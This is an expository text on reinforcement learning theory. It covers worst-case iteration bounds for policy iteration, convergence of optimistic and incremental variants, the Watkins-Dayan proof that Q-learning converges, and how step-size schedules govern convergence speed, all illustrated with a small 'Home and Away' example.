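With 100 states, ten actions in each and γ = 0.9, Scherrer's bound is 21,600 rounds, while Ye's original formula gives about 10.4 million. At γ = 0.99, Scherrer's bound rises to about 415,000. For Home and Away at γ = 0.9, it is 48 rounds, which is weaker than the limit of four that comes from counting the policies.

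For a fixed γ, these bounds make policy iteration strongly polynomial. This means that the number of arithmetic operations grows at most polynomially with the number of variables and constraints, whatever the numerical values of the coefficients, and that the numbers in the calculation stay manageable in length. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and proves the same property for a version of policy iteration that allows for errors in the transition probabilities.

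The bound is much weaker if γ can vary with the problem. A discount factor with 100 nines after the decimal point takes only about 100 digits to write, but it makes 1/(1 − γ) equal to 10¹⁰⁰. Linear programming solves discounted MDPs in polynomial time for any discount factor, so a slow run of policy iteration doesn't mean the problem itself is hard.

### Exponential slowdown

*Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (Fearnley, 2010) constructs MDPs with total or average reward on which Howard's rule takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of states. Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers (2012) extended the result to discounted problems with γ close to 1.

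Fearnley's construction relies on policy iteration evaluating a new action as if the agent took it once and then returned to the old policy. Suppose an action has a one in a thousand chance of reaching a state worth 100 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, in a state worth 0 under the old policy. Policy iteration values the action at only 0.1, so it would choose an alternative worth 0.2 instead. Without discounting, taking the action every time is worth 100, because the agent eventually reaches the better state.

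He used actions of this kind as the bits of a binary counter. Other actions at the same states have slightly larger gains for several rounds, which delays the switch that turns a bit on. The delay is shorter for low-order bits, so they turn on first. When a higher bit turns on, the lower ones reset to 0 and the delays start again. Policy iteration therefore passes through every number the counter can hold, and each policy is better than the last.

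This mechanism needs random transitions, and the known lower bounds for deterministic problems were much smaller. In *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025) built average-reward examples with 2n states and about 1.5n² actions on which policy iteration takes about n²/2 rounds. A long-standing conjecture was that the number of rounds for deterministic problems never exceeds the number of state-action pairs.

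Zhong and Ye (2026) disproved the conjecture in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, using an average-reward construction with at most four actions per state. They also proved that Howard's rule can take exponentially many rounds on discounted problems, even with deterministic transitions and at most two actions per state.

The discounted construction stores a binary number twice, in two groups of states. For each bit, the policy chooses between a route that represents 0 and a route that represents 1. The routes in each group form a cycle that the agent repeats forever. A route for 1 contains a reward and, two steps later, an equal penalty. Because γ < 1, the earlier reward counts slightly more than the penalty. The rewards for higher bits are large enough that increasing the number by one always increases the value of the cycle.

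Howard's rule adds one to the number in five rounds:

1. The first group sets all its bits to 1, while other states in that group identify which bits of the next number should be 0. The second group keeps the old number.
2. The first group changes those bits to 0 and so contains the new number. Its route still leads into the second group's old cycle, so the agent collects the new rewards only once.
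3. The first group's route closes into a cycle of its own, and the agent now collects the new rewards repeatedly.
4. The second group's routes connect to this better cycle.
5. The second group copies the new number and forms its own cycle again.

With d bits, the construction has 118d + 9 states, and policy iteration takes at least 5(2ᵈ − 2) rounds. For d = 30, that is 3,549 states and more than 5 billion rounds.

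The proof uses the discount factor γ = 1 − 1/(4ᴺ r_max), where N is the number of states and r_max is the size of the largest reward or penalty. For the thirty-bit counter, 1 − γ is smaller than 10⁻²¹⁰⁰. The full count is therefore consistent with Scherrer's bound, which grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the bound limits Howard's rule to about 222,000 rounds on the same states and actions, too few for the full count.

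The slowdown does not require large rewards. Zhong and Ye also give discounted examples with integer rewards from 0 to 88 on which the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial. In their main construction, even halving the gap between the starting policy's value and the optimal value takes exponentially many rounds, so stopping early would not help much.

### Changing one state at a time

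Dantzig's rule, from George Dantzig's simplex method for linear programming, finds the state and action with the largest advantage, switches the policy to that action in that state only, and evaluates the new policy before making another switch. Post and Ye (2015) proved in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* that the rule is strongly polynomial on deterministic discounted problems for every discount factor.

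Their proof uses the fact that, in a deterministic problem, the path from any state under a fixed policy ends in a cycle. They show that Dantzig's rule either finishes or creates a new cycle within a polynomial number of rounds, and that each new cycle removes at least 1/n of the remaining shortfall, summed over all states. Scherrer explains that this reduction is difficult to prove for Howard's rule because several simultaneous switches can interfere with one another and leave only a small improvement.

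Zhong and Ye compare Dantzig's rule with Howard's rule on a four-bit version of their counter. Dantzig's rule can go from 0000 to 1111 through 1000, 1100 and 1110, changing the most valuable bit first and each bit only once. Howard's rule repeatedly sets and clears the lower bits as it counts.

Policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds if it changes the action in only one state per round. Melekopoglou and Condon (1994) showed this for several such single-switch rules. Consul, Dedhia and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Lower Bounds for Simple Policy Iteration*, extended such a lower bound from two actions per state to any number k, using a rule that chooses the state by its index. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, note that single-switch policy iteration can be exponentially slow whatever the discount factor. Dantzig's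 rule avoids this at a fixed discount factor because it picks the largest advantage.

Policy iteration is no longer guaranteed to finish quickly in harder settings. In *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex*, Qiao and Yao (2026) cite an exponential lower bound by Disser and Mosis for total reward with random transitions, and prove one for deterministic two-player games.

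| Setting | Howard's rule | Dantzig's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount factor | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Deterministic transitions, any discount factor | Can be exponential | Polynomial |
| Random transitions, total reward | Can be exponential | Can be exponential |

These are worst cases, and Howard's rule usually stops quickly. Scherrer reports that on randomly generated MDPs the number of rounds often grows more slowly than the number of states. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij describe work on whether small random changes to a difficult problem remove the slowdown. Loff and Skomra (2024) proved that the expected running time becomes polynomial for deterministic problems with such changes. Christ and Yannakakis (2023) showed that it can still grow faster than any polynomial for average-reward problems with random transitions.

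### When evaluation is not exact

The policy improvement theorem assumes the true values of the current policy. If the values contain errors, an action with a negative advantage can appear to have a positive one. In Home and Away, suppose that every evaluation returns a value 0.5 too high at Home and 0.5 too low at Away. Under the optimal policy, the algorithm estimates 17.65 for staying at Home and 17.55 for going, so it switches to staying. In the next round it estimates 10.45 for staying and 17.55 for going, so it switches back. The policy alternates forever between going, which has a return of 18 from Home, and staying, which has a return of 10.

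*Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1996) bounds the eventual loss by 2γδ/(1 − γ)² when each evaluation is accurate to within δ and the improvement step is exact. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 90, but no policy in Home and Away can lose more than 20.

Evaluation can also be incomplete but free of random errors. Optimistic policy iteration changes the policy before it has finished evaluating it, for example after a fixed number of sweeps with T_π. If every sweep covers all states, this still converges for γ < 1. To see why, define the excess of a table as the largest amount by which any entry exceeds its Bellman update. If π is greedy for the table, m sweeps with T_π multiply the excess by at most γᵐ. Once the excess is zero, the values rise toward V*.

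*Analysis of Some Incremental Variants of Policy Iteration* (Williams and Baird, 1993) shows that a variant of policy iteration can cycle forever if it evaluates and improves one state at a time in an arbitrary order, even if it keeps doing both in every state.

A problem with four states, rooms 1 to 4 in a ring, shows how this happens. In each room, crossing gives a reward of 1 and leads to the opposite room, while stepping back gives 0 and leads to the previous room (room 4 from room 1). With γ = 0.9, always crossing is optimal and has value 10 in every room. The initial values of rooms 1 to 4 are 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the initial policy crosses in room 2 and steps back in the others.

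| Operation | Calculation | Values of rooms 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve and evaluate room 3 | Crossing 10, stepping back 9: cross | 10, 10, 10, 0 |
| Improve room 2 only | Crossing 1, stepping back 9: step back | 10, 10, 10, 0 |
| Evaluate room 1 only | Current action is stepping back: 0.9 × 0 | 0, 10, 10, 0 |

The values and the policy are now the same as at the start, but shifted by one room. Repeating the three operations, shifted by one room each time, restores the starting values and policy after four repetitions. The algorithm has then evaluated and improved every room, and it can repeat this cycle forever.

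The last operation causes the problem, because it evaluates room 1 with an outdated action. Stepping back was the better choice when room 4 had a value of 10, but that value has since dropped to 0. If the algorithm improved each room immediately before evaluating it, each pair of operations would be one update of asynchronous value iteration, which converges. Williams and Baird also proved that if no initial value is above its one-step update under the initial policy, the algorithm converges with any order that keeps evaluating and improving every state. The example does not meet this condition, because room 1 starts at 10 and its update is 0.

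### Learning from complete returns

A learner without a model can estimate a policy's values by following the policy and averaging the returns. Tsitsiklis (2002), in *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*, proved that a method of this kind converges with probability 1 for discounted problems if it updates all entries at the same rate. It moves the table a fraction α of the way toward the current greedy policy's values and then computes a new greedy policy:

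V_new = (1 − α)V + αV^π

Leaving out the sampling noise, the key step takes one line. The update T_π turns a weighted average of two tables into the same weighted average of their updates, and it leaves V^π unchanged. Therefore

V_new − T_πV_new = (1 − α)(V − T_πV),

and the excess shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − α in every round. If α differs between states, this equation no longer holds.

Monte Carlo control with exploring starts, a standard textbook algorithm, begins each episode from a randomly chosen state and action and then follows the current greedy policy to the end. It averages the observed return into the estimate for every state-action pair in the episode, so pairs that the current policy visits more often get more updates. Sutton and Barto point out that the algorithm can't settle on a suboptimal policy, because the estimates would approach that policy's true values and the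 improvement step would then change the policy. This doesn't rule out the policy changing forever, and they describe convergence as a fundamental open question.

In *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 on problems in which an optimal policy never revisits a state within an episode. These include deterministic episodic problems and any problem whose state contains the time step. The paper also cites a counterexample by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1996) in which the algorithm need not converge. A proof for all finite MDPs would therefore need a further condition, such as the equal update rates in Tsitsiklis's theorem.

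## What does the proof that Q-learning converges require?

The proof that Q-learning converges requires a finite table, a fixed decision problem with a discount factor below 1, rewards with limited variance, infinitely many updates of every state-action pair, and step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The proof follows the contraction argument for value iteration, but it must also show that the errors from sampling one next state, instead of averaging over all of them, cancel out over time.

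### The theorem

Watkins and Dayan state their 1992 theorem for a finite MDP with γ < 1 and a learner that keeps Q in a lookup table. Write αᵢ(s,a) for the step size at the i-th update of the pair (s,a). The theorem assumes that

- no reward exceeds some fixed number R in size,
- every step size lies between 0 and 1, and
- for every pair, Σᵢ αᵢ(s,a) = ∞ and Σᵢ αᵢ(s,a)² < ∞.

Every entry Q(s,a) then converges to Q*(s,a) with probability 1, whatever numbers the table started with.

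The conditions on the two sums are called the Robbins-Monro conditions, after Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who founded stochastic approximation theory in 1951. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy them, because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 0.64. A constant step size violates the condition on the squares, and step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on violate the condition on the plain sum.

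Both sums run over the updates of one pair, so they depend on when the learner tries that pair. Suppose the step size at time t is 1/t, and the learner tries a pair only at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It tries the pair infinitely often, but the pair's step sizes add up to 1, so the theorem does not apply.

Regehr and Ayoub point out that the condition on the plain sum implies infinitely many visits to every pair, since finitely many numbers below 1 cannot add up to infinity. Watkins and Dayan call infinitely many visits the most important condition of the theorem. They argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition, because any finite set of random samples can be misleading.

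### A deck of cards

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses the learner's experience to build an artificial decision problem called the action-replay process, which they describe as a card game. Each update becomes a card that records the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size. The cards are stacked with the newest on top, and a bottom card holds the initial table.

A player in state s who chooses action a throws away cards from the top of the deck until one matches s and a. The player then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α, the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and continues with the cards below it. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps looking. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial value for s and a, and the game ends.

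The five steps from the first section, with α = ½ and a table of zeros, give these cards.

| Card | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (top) | Home | go | 0 | Away |
| 4 | Away | return | 0 | Home |
| 3 | Away | stay | 2 | Away |
| 2 | Home | go | 0 | Away |
| 1 | Home | stay | 1 | Home |

Suppose the player is at Home with the full deck and chooses to go. Card 5 comes up heads half the time and takes the player to Away with four cards left. The best action there is to stay, which is worth 1 because card 3 gives a reward of 2 with probability ½. On tails, card 2 may still take the player to Away, but then no card for Away remains. Going is therefore worth ½ × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, the same as the entry that Q-learning had computed.

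At every step of learning, the Q-learning table gives the exact optimal values of the card game. When a card for (s,a) with step size α is added, a player who takes action a in state s plays the game as it was before with probability 1 − α. With probability α, the player gets r and continues from s′ with the older cards. The new value of (s,a) is therefore (1 − α) times the old value plus α times (r + γ max Q(s′,a′)), which is the Q-learning update.

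The proof must still show that the card game comes to resemble the real problem as the deck grows. The chance that a player gets tails on every card in a run of matching cards is the product of the factors 1 − α, which is at most exp(−Σα). Because the step sizes sum to infinity, this chance shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, so a player who starts high in the deck almost never reaches its early cards within a given number of moves. Each new card moves the game's average reward and transition probabilities for its state-action pair a fraction α of the way toward a new sample. The Robbins-Monro conditions make such running averages converge to the true values.

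The last step of the proof uses discounting. Rewards after the first m moves contribute at most γᵐR/(1 − γ) to a value, and two problems with nearly equal rewards and probabilities have nearly equal values over m moves. To get an error below 0.4 in Home and Away, the proof uses m = 55, because it allows a sixth of the error for later rewards.

The card game also shows how Q-learning relates to methods that estimate a model. A learner that kept its old cards and repeatedly put them back lower in the deck would, in the limit, compute the best policy for the transitions and rewards it had observed.

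### The error as a recursion

The card game is specific to Q-learning. In *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) gave a proof based on stochastic approximation, the study of procedures that repeatedly refine an estimate of a quantity using noisy measurements. Tsitsiklis developed a similar proof at about the same time.

Many existing results in that field did not directly apply because they relied on a smooth measure of distance, such as Euclidean distance, in which the Bellman operator need not be a contraction. For example, two value tables might both give Home a value of 18 but give Away values of 20 and 21. After one sweep, they differ by 0.9 in both entries. The largest difference falls from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean distance rises from 1 to 1.27.

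Let Δ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q*(s,a) be the error of an entry. Subtracting Q*(s,a) from both sides of the Q-learning update gives

Δ_new(s,a) = (1 − α) Δ(s,a) + α F, where F = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q*(s,a).

F is the error of the new evidence. It is random, because r and s′ are, so the proof splits it into its average and the rest:

F = E[F] + ξ.

E[F] is the average of F given everything that has happened so far, and ξ is noise with an average of zero. Averaging r + γ max Q(s′,a′) over the possible rewards and next states gives the Bellman update of the table, (TQ)(s,a). Since Q* = TQ*, the average is the difference between two Bellman updates, and the contraction inequality bounds it:

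|E[F]| = |(TQ)(s,a) − (TQ*)(s,a)| ≤ γ‖Δ‖.

On average, then, new evidence for any pair is closer to the truth than the worst entry in the table.

This step depends on storing Q-values instead of state values. In the equation for Q*, the maximum is inside the average over next states, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate, whereas in the equation for V* the maximum is outside the average. If two actions each give a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, the expected reward of each is 1. But if a learner sampled one reward from each action and used the larger to estimate V*, its estimate would average 1.5, which is too high.

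The error itself now splits into two parts, Δ = δ + w, that follow separate recursions:

δ_new = (1 − α)δ + α E[F]

w_new = (1 − α)w + α ξ

The noise part w starts at zero, and δ starts at the initial error.

### Why the noise averages out

Home and Away has no randomness, so suppose that staying Home gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance instead of always 1. Q* stays the same, but each update of the entry for staying Home now contains a noise term of +1 or −1 from the reward. With step sizes ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, w after k updates is the sum of the k noise terms divided by k + 1. After 99 updates its typical size is about 0.1.

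For other step sizes fixed in advance, square the recursion for w and take averages. The product of w and ξ averages to zero, because ξ has mean zero whatever happened before. If the variance of ξ is at most C, then

E[w_new²] ≤ (1 − α)² E[w²] + α²C.

Each update multiplies the average of w² by (1 − α)² and adds at most α²C. Because the values of α² have a finite sum, the total noise added after a late enough time is as small as one likes. Because the values of α have an infinite sum, the repeated factors of (1 − α)² shrink everything added before that time toward zero. The average of w² therefore goes to zero. Jaakkola and colleagues use a 1956 theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky to get the stronger result that w itself goes to zero with probability 1.

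The variance bound C holds because the noise depends on the table, and bounded rewards keep the table from growing without limit. If all entries start within R/(1 − γ) of zero, every target is at most R + γR/(1 − γ) = R/(1 − γ) in size. An update only averages an entry with a target, so the entries stay within that range. In Home and Away, entries that start between −20 and 20 stay there.

### Why the rest shrinks

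The remaining argument is the one for asynchronous value iteration with a margin for noise. Suppose that from some time on, every error is at most D, and start w again from zero at that time. New evidence then has an average error of at most γD. An entry's error, leaving out the noise, is therefore at most Y, where Y starts at D and follows

Y_new = (1 − α)Y + αγD.

Each update multiplies the gap between Y and γD by 1 − α. The step sizes sum to infinity, so the product of these factors is zero and Y decreases to γD. Let ε > 0 be small enough that γ(1 + 2ε) < 1. Eventually Y stays below γ(1 + ε)D and the noise stays below γεD, so every error is at most γ(1 + 2ε)D from then on. Repeating the argument from each new bound brings the error to zero.

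With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, each round multiplies the bound by 0.918. The bound starts at 20 and takes 46 rounds to fall below 0.4, where the greedy choice at Home becomes safe. Exact value iteration takes 38 sweeps to get that low. Each sweep takes a fixed amount of work, but a round lasts until every entry has had enough updates and the noise has become small enough.

### A lemma that tolerates a fading disturbance

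Nothing in this argument is specific to Q-learning except the contraction inequality. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, state it as a general lemma. Consider a process

Δ_{t+1}(x) = (1 − α_t(x)) Δ_t(x) + α_t(x) F_t(x)

and let P_t stand for everything that has happened up to the choice of α_t, but before F_t is known. Then Δ_t converges to zero with probability 1 if

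1. x ranges over a finite set,
2. the step sizes α_t(x) lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions for every x,
3. ‖E[F_t | P_t]‖ ≤ κ‖Δ_t‖ + c_t, where κ < 1 and c_t goes to zero with probability 1, and
4. the variance of F_t(x) given P_t is at most K(1 + ‖Δ_t‖)² for some constant K.

The norm is the largest absolute entry, possibly with a fixed positive weight for each x, as in problems that end. For Q-learning, x is a state-action pair, κ is γ and c_t is zero.

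The lemma adds the term c_t to the 1993 theorem. This term allows the evidence to be biased, as long as the bias shrinks to zero. In the shrinking argument, c_t eventually falls below any given fraction of D, and from then on it reduces the margin only a little further. If c_t stayed at a constant c, the bound on the error would stop falling near c/(1 − κ). With κ = 0.9, that is ten times the bias, so a permanent bias of 0.04 in every reward could eliminate the margin of 0.4 at Home.

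Singh and colleagues needed the lemma for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Exploration makes this target too low on average, and c_t measures the shortfall, which goes to zero if the agent gradually stops exploring. The lemma also covers a faulty reward sensor whose average error goes to zero, however slowly, because condition 3 doesn't require any particular rate.

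### Erratic rewards, old data and informed choices

Tsitsiklis required the rewards to have finite variance instead of a bound, so they may follow an unbounded distribution such as the normal. The simple argument that the table stays within R/(1 − γ) then fails, and he had to prove separately that the table stays bounded. His proof divides the noise by a scale that increases only when the table's entries exceed it. The scaled noise shrinks toward zero, and the contraction then keeps the entries from exceeding the scale again.

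Some limit on the randomness of the rewards is necessary. Suppose a reward exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) for every x above 1. Its mean is 3, but its variance is infinite. With step sizes k^(−0.6), which satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, the k-th reward times its step size exceeds 1 with probability k^(−0.9). The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so if the rewards are independent, jumps of this size keep happening forever and the entry never converges.

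Like Bertsekas, he also allows parallel processors to use outdated copies of other entries. Once every error is at most D, any copy made after that time also has an error of at most D, so the shrinking argument can continue as soon as the processors have discarded the older copies. The delay need not have an upper limit.

For an agent that learns while it acts, the most important change is that Tsitsiklis's proof lets the learner choose the next state-action pair and the step size based on everything it has seen so far. Tsitsiklis observed that the 1992 proof implicitly treats the step sizes as fixed in advance, including which pair gets an update at which time. Read strictly, this assumption excludes an agent that picks its actions from its current table, or one that follows a trajectory.

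The learner may not wait to see a result before deciding how much to update on it. Suppose that staying Home in Home and Away gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the learner skips the update whenever the reward is 0. Its entry for staying Home then converges to 20 instead of 17.2, because it updates only on rewards of 2. Going is still worth 18, so the greedy policy stays Home and collects 1 per step on average.

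### The assumptions one by one

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | One time exists after which all errors are below the new bound | Each entry may improve while the largest error never falls |
| One table entry per pair | An update leaves the other entries alone | Correcting one entry can worsen others, and the values can diverge |
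| The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action | The average evidence for a pair is its Bellman update | One entry mixes situations that call for different actions |
| Rewards and transitions do not change | Every update pulls toward the same Q* | The target moves, for instance because another agent is learning too |
| γ < 1, or every policy reaches an end | Average evidence beats the worst entry by a fixed factor | Values can grow forever, or the equation can have many solutions |
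| Bounded rewards, or finite variance | The noise has bounded variance while the table is bounded | Rare huge rewards can keep knocking an entry off course |
| Every pair gets updates forever | Every entry is pulled down to γD | An agent that never tries going keeps a 0 there and stays Home |
| Step sizes sum to infinity | The initial error disappears | An entry can stop partway to its true value |
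| Squared step sizes have a finite sum | The noise disappears | With constant steps, entries can fluctuate forever |
| The learner picks the pair and step size before seeing the outcome | The noise has mean zero given the past | Selective updating makes staying Home look worth 20 |

These assumptions are sufficient, but Q-learning can often converge on a particular problem without all of them. For example, the deterministic version of Home and Away has no noise, so Q-learning converges with a constant step size of ½, as long as the learner keeps trying every state-action pair.

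### Machine-checked proofs

The 2020 Coq proofs for value iteration and policy iteration involve no sampling. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) proves Dvoretzky's theorem, also in Coq, and describes this as the first formal proof of any theorem in stochastic approximation. Jaakkola and colleagues used Dvoretzky's theorem to handle the noise in Q-learning, but the 2022 paper does not prove anything about Q-learning itself.

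*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) presents what it describes as the first formal verification that Q-learning converges, written in Lean 4, a proof-checking program like Coq. One motive was that published proofs in the field contain errors. The paper cites a peer-reviewed 2012 article whose erratum withdraws a major result.

The formal theorem differs from the one of 1992 in what it assumes.

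| | Watkins and Dayan | Zhang's theorem in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Random, bounded | A fixed function of state and action |
| Source of the data | Any sequence of tried pairs that meets the step-size conditions | One continuous run under a fixed policy |
| Step sizes | Robbins-Monro conditions along the visits to each pair | 1/(t + 2)^ν at time t, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1 |

The formal version also assumes that the sequence of state-action pairs is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that every pair can be reached from every other. Aperiodic means that the possible numbers of steps between visits to the same pair are not all multiples of some number above 1. Under these assumptions, every pair gets a positive share of the updates in the long run. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its action in Home and Away satisfies both.

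With these assumptions, the theorem no longer has to assume the condition on each pair's step sizes. According to Zhang, a proof from Dvoretzky's theorem would have to show that the step sizes used on visits to each pair sum to infinity, which is hard to formalize. Zhang instead uses the p-norm with a large p, a smooth distance that closely approximates the largest error, and shows that this distance tends to shrink from one block of steps to the next. For the coin-tossing agent, whose average update contracts by a factor of 0.975, p must be at least 55. The lower limit of 2/3 on ν comes from the proof method. A simpler version of the theorem, for independent samples, allows any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions.

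The formal theorem does not cover standard ε-greedy learning, because the agent's policy changes with its Q-table. Zhang expects that covering such agents will need major changes to the framework. The formal theorem is therefore narrower than Tsitsiklis's, though much more certain. The checker verifies that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the designer of a learning system still has to show that the system satisfies them.

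### No deadline and no rule for acting

The theorem contains no time bound, and its assumptions are too weak to give one. The Robbins-Monro conditions concern infinite sums, so they still hold if the first trillion step sizes are changed to any other numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose each of these step sizes is 10⁻¹⁵, and the learner starts from zeros in Home and Away and tries the four pairs in rotation. After a trillion updates, every entry is still below 0.001 and the greedy policy still stays at Home. The theorem still guarantees that, with probability 1, there is a time after which all errors are below 0.4 and the greedy choice at Home is to go. Bounds on that time need further assumptions about the step sizes and the visits.

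The theorem also does not specify how the agent acts while it learns, as the coin-tossing agent showed, and Singh and colleagues note that the earlier convergence results give no useful guidance on this. The updates may even come from a record of someone else's choices, in which case the table converges to Q* although the learner never acts.

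## How do step sizes decide whether and how fast Q-learning converges?

Q-learning converges with any step sizes that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions, but its speed depends greatly on which ones are used. On a problem with one state and one action, one standard schedule takes about five billion updates to cut the error tenfold, while another takes 90.

### One state, one action

Suppose the only action pays 1 and leads back to the only state. With γ = 0.9 the true value is 10. Q-learning moves its single entry a fraction α of the way toward 1 + 0.9Q, so the error e = Q − 10 follows

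e_new = (1 − 0.1α) e.

Even an update with α = 1 removes only a tenth of the error, because the target carries over the other nine tenths.

For small steps, the factor 1 − 0.1α is close to exp(−0.1α). To cut the error tenfold, the step sizes must therefore add up to about 23, which is ln 10 divided by 0.1, and every further tenfold cut takes another 23. This is why the first Robbins-Monro condition requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum. Step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only 0.64, so an entry that starts at 0 rises toward 0.63 but never passes it, however many rewards the learner receives.

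If the n-th update has step size 1/n, the fraction of the error left after n updates is

0.9/1 × 1.9/2 × 2.9/3 × … × (n − 0.1)/n,

which for large n is close to 0.936 n^(−0.1). It falls to one tenth when n^0.1 = 9.36, so n is about 5.1 billion.

With the step size 1/(1 + 0.1n), the n-th factor is (1 + 0.1(n − 1))/(1 + 0.1n). Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the product of the first n factors is 1/(1 + 0.1n), which equals one tenth at n = 90.

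The step size 1/n is the usual choice for averaging measurements of a fixed quantity. Q-learning's targets change as the table does, and the early ones are computed from inaccurate values. With the step size 1/n, each table entry is the plain average of all its targets so far, so the latest tenth of them has a tenth of the weight. With 1/(1 + 0.1n), the latest tenth has about 65% of the weight.

### What noise adds

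Now let the reward be 0 or 2 with equal chance. Each update adds α times a noise term of +1 or −1 to the error, and the variance v of the error follows

v_new = (1 − 0.1α)² v + α².

With a constant step size, v settles at α/(0.2 − 0.01α), or roughly 5α. The typical error is its square root.

| Step size | Updates to cut the initial error 10 times | 100 times | Typical error from random rewards in the long run |
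|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 5.1 billion | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Falls as n^(−0.1) |
| 1/n^0.8 | 4,900 | 104,000 | Falls as n^(−0.4) |
| 1/(1 + 0.1n) | 90 | 990 | Falls as n^(−0.5) |
| 0.5 | 45 | 90 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 459 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 0.22 |

Q-learning with step size 1/n converges slowly even if the entry starts at its correct value of 10. The first update has a step size of 1, so it moves the entry to 9 or 11, and this error then shrinks as slowly as any other.

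Constant steps violate the Robbins-Monro condition that the squared steps have a finite sum. Steps of 1/√n also violate it, but in this example their noise still dies out because 5α goes to zero. Wainwright's *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) gives finite-time bounds for steps 1/n^ω with any ω between 0 and 1, including those with ω ≤ 1/2, which violate the condition.

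The condition that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum matters when we know only that the noise has bounded variance. Suppose the noise at an update with step size α is +1/α or −1/α, with probability α²/2 each, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 1, but each nonzero noise term moves the entry by 1. If the noise terms are independent, these moves happen infinitely often exactly when the squares of the step sizes have an infinite sum.

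### Why the step 1/n is so slow

Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, found the same exponent in general problems. He assumed step sizes of 1/n, with n counting the updates of each pair separately, and samples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Let R be the sampling probability of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common one. With probability 1, the error after t samples is then at most of order

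t^(−R(1−γ)) if R(1 − γ) < ½, and √(log log t / t) otherwise.

With equal sampling and γ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.1, as in the one-state example. If the learner samples one state-action pair twice as often as another, the exponent drops to 0.05, and cutting the bound tenfold takes 10²⁰ times as many samples. Szepesvári noted that the bound is not tight for unequal sampling. He added that a learner gets the faster rate for every γ if it estimates the transition probabilities and rewards by plain averages and then solves the estimated problem.

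In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved that with step size 1/n the learning time can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and gave a simple example where it does. In the one-state problem with γ = 0.99, Q-learning takes more than 10⁹⁹ updates to cut the error tenfold with step size 1/n, but only 900 with 1/(1 + 0.01n).

They also proved that steps of 1/n^ω, with ω between ½ and 1, make the time polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). Their bound for an accuracy of ε is the number of state-action pairs times

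(1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1 − γ))^(1/(1−ω)).

The first term comes from noise and shrinks as ω approaches 1, which makes the steps smaller. The second comes from the initial error and shrinks as the steps get larger. The exponents of 1/(1 − γ) in the two terms both equal 5 at ω = 4/5.

*Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (Devraj and Meyn, 2020) describes the same slowness statistically. For an ordinary average of n samples, n times the mean-squared error approaches a finite number, the asymptotic variance. The paper shows that for Q-learning with step size 1/n, the asymptotic variance is infinite whenever γ > ½. This result assumes that the next state's optimal value is random for some state-action pair, that the optimal policy is unique, and that the behaviour policy is fixed and keeps reaching every pair. At γ = 0.9, the mean-squared error falls no faster than n^(−0.2), so halving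 the typical error takes at least about a thousand times as many updates.

The threshold of ½ also follows from the one-state problem. With step sizes g/n, an old error decays at the rate n^(−g(1−γ)), while noise averages out at the rate n^(−½). The old error decays more slowly than the noise if g(1 − γ) < ½, which for g = 1 means γ > ½. Devraj and Meyn therefore rescale the step to 1/((1 − γ)n), so that the old error decays at the rate n^(−1) and the asymptotic variance is finite. The step 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) has the same asymptotic variance and never exceeds 1.

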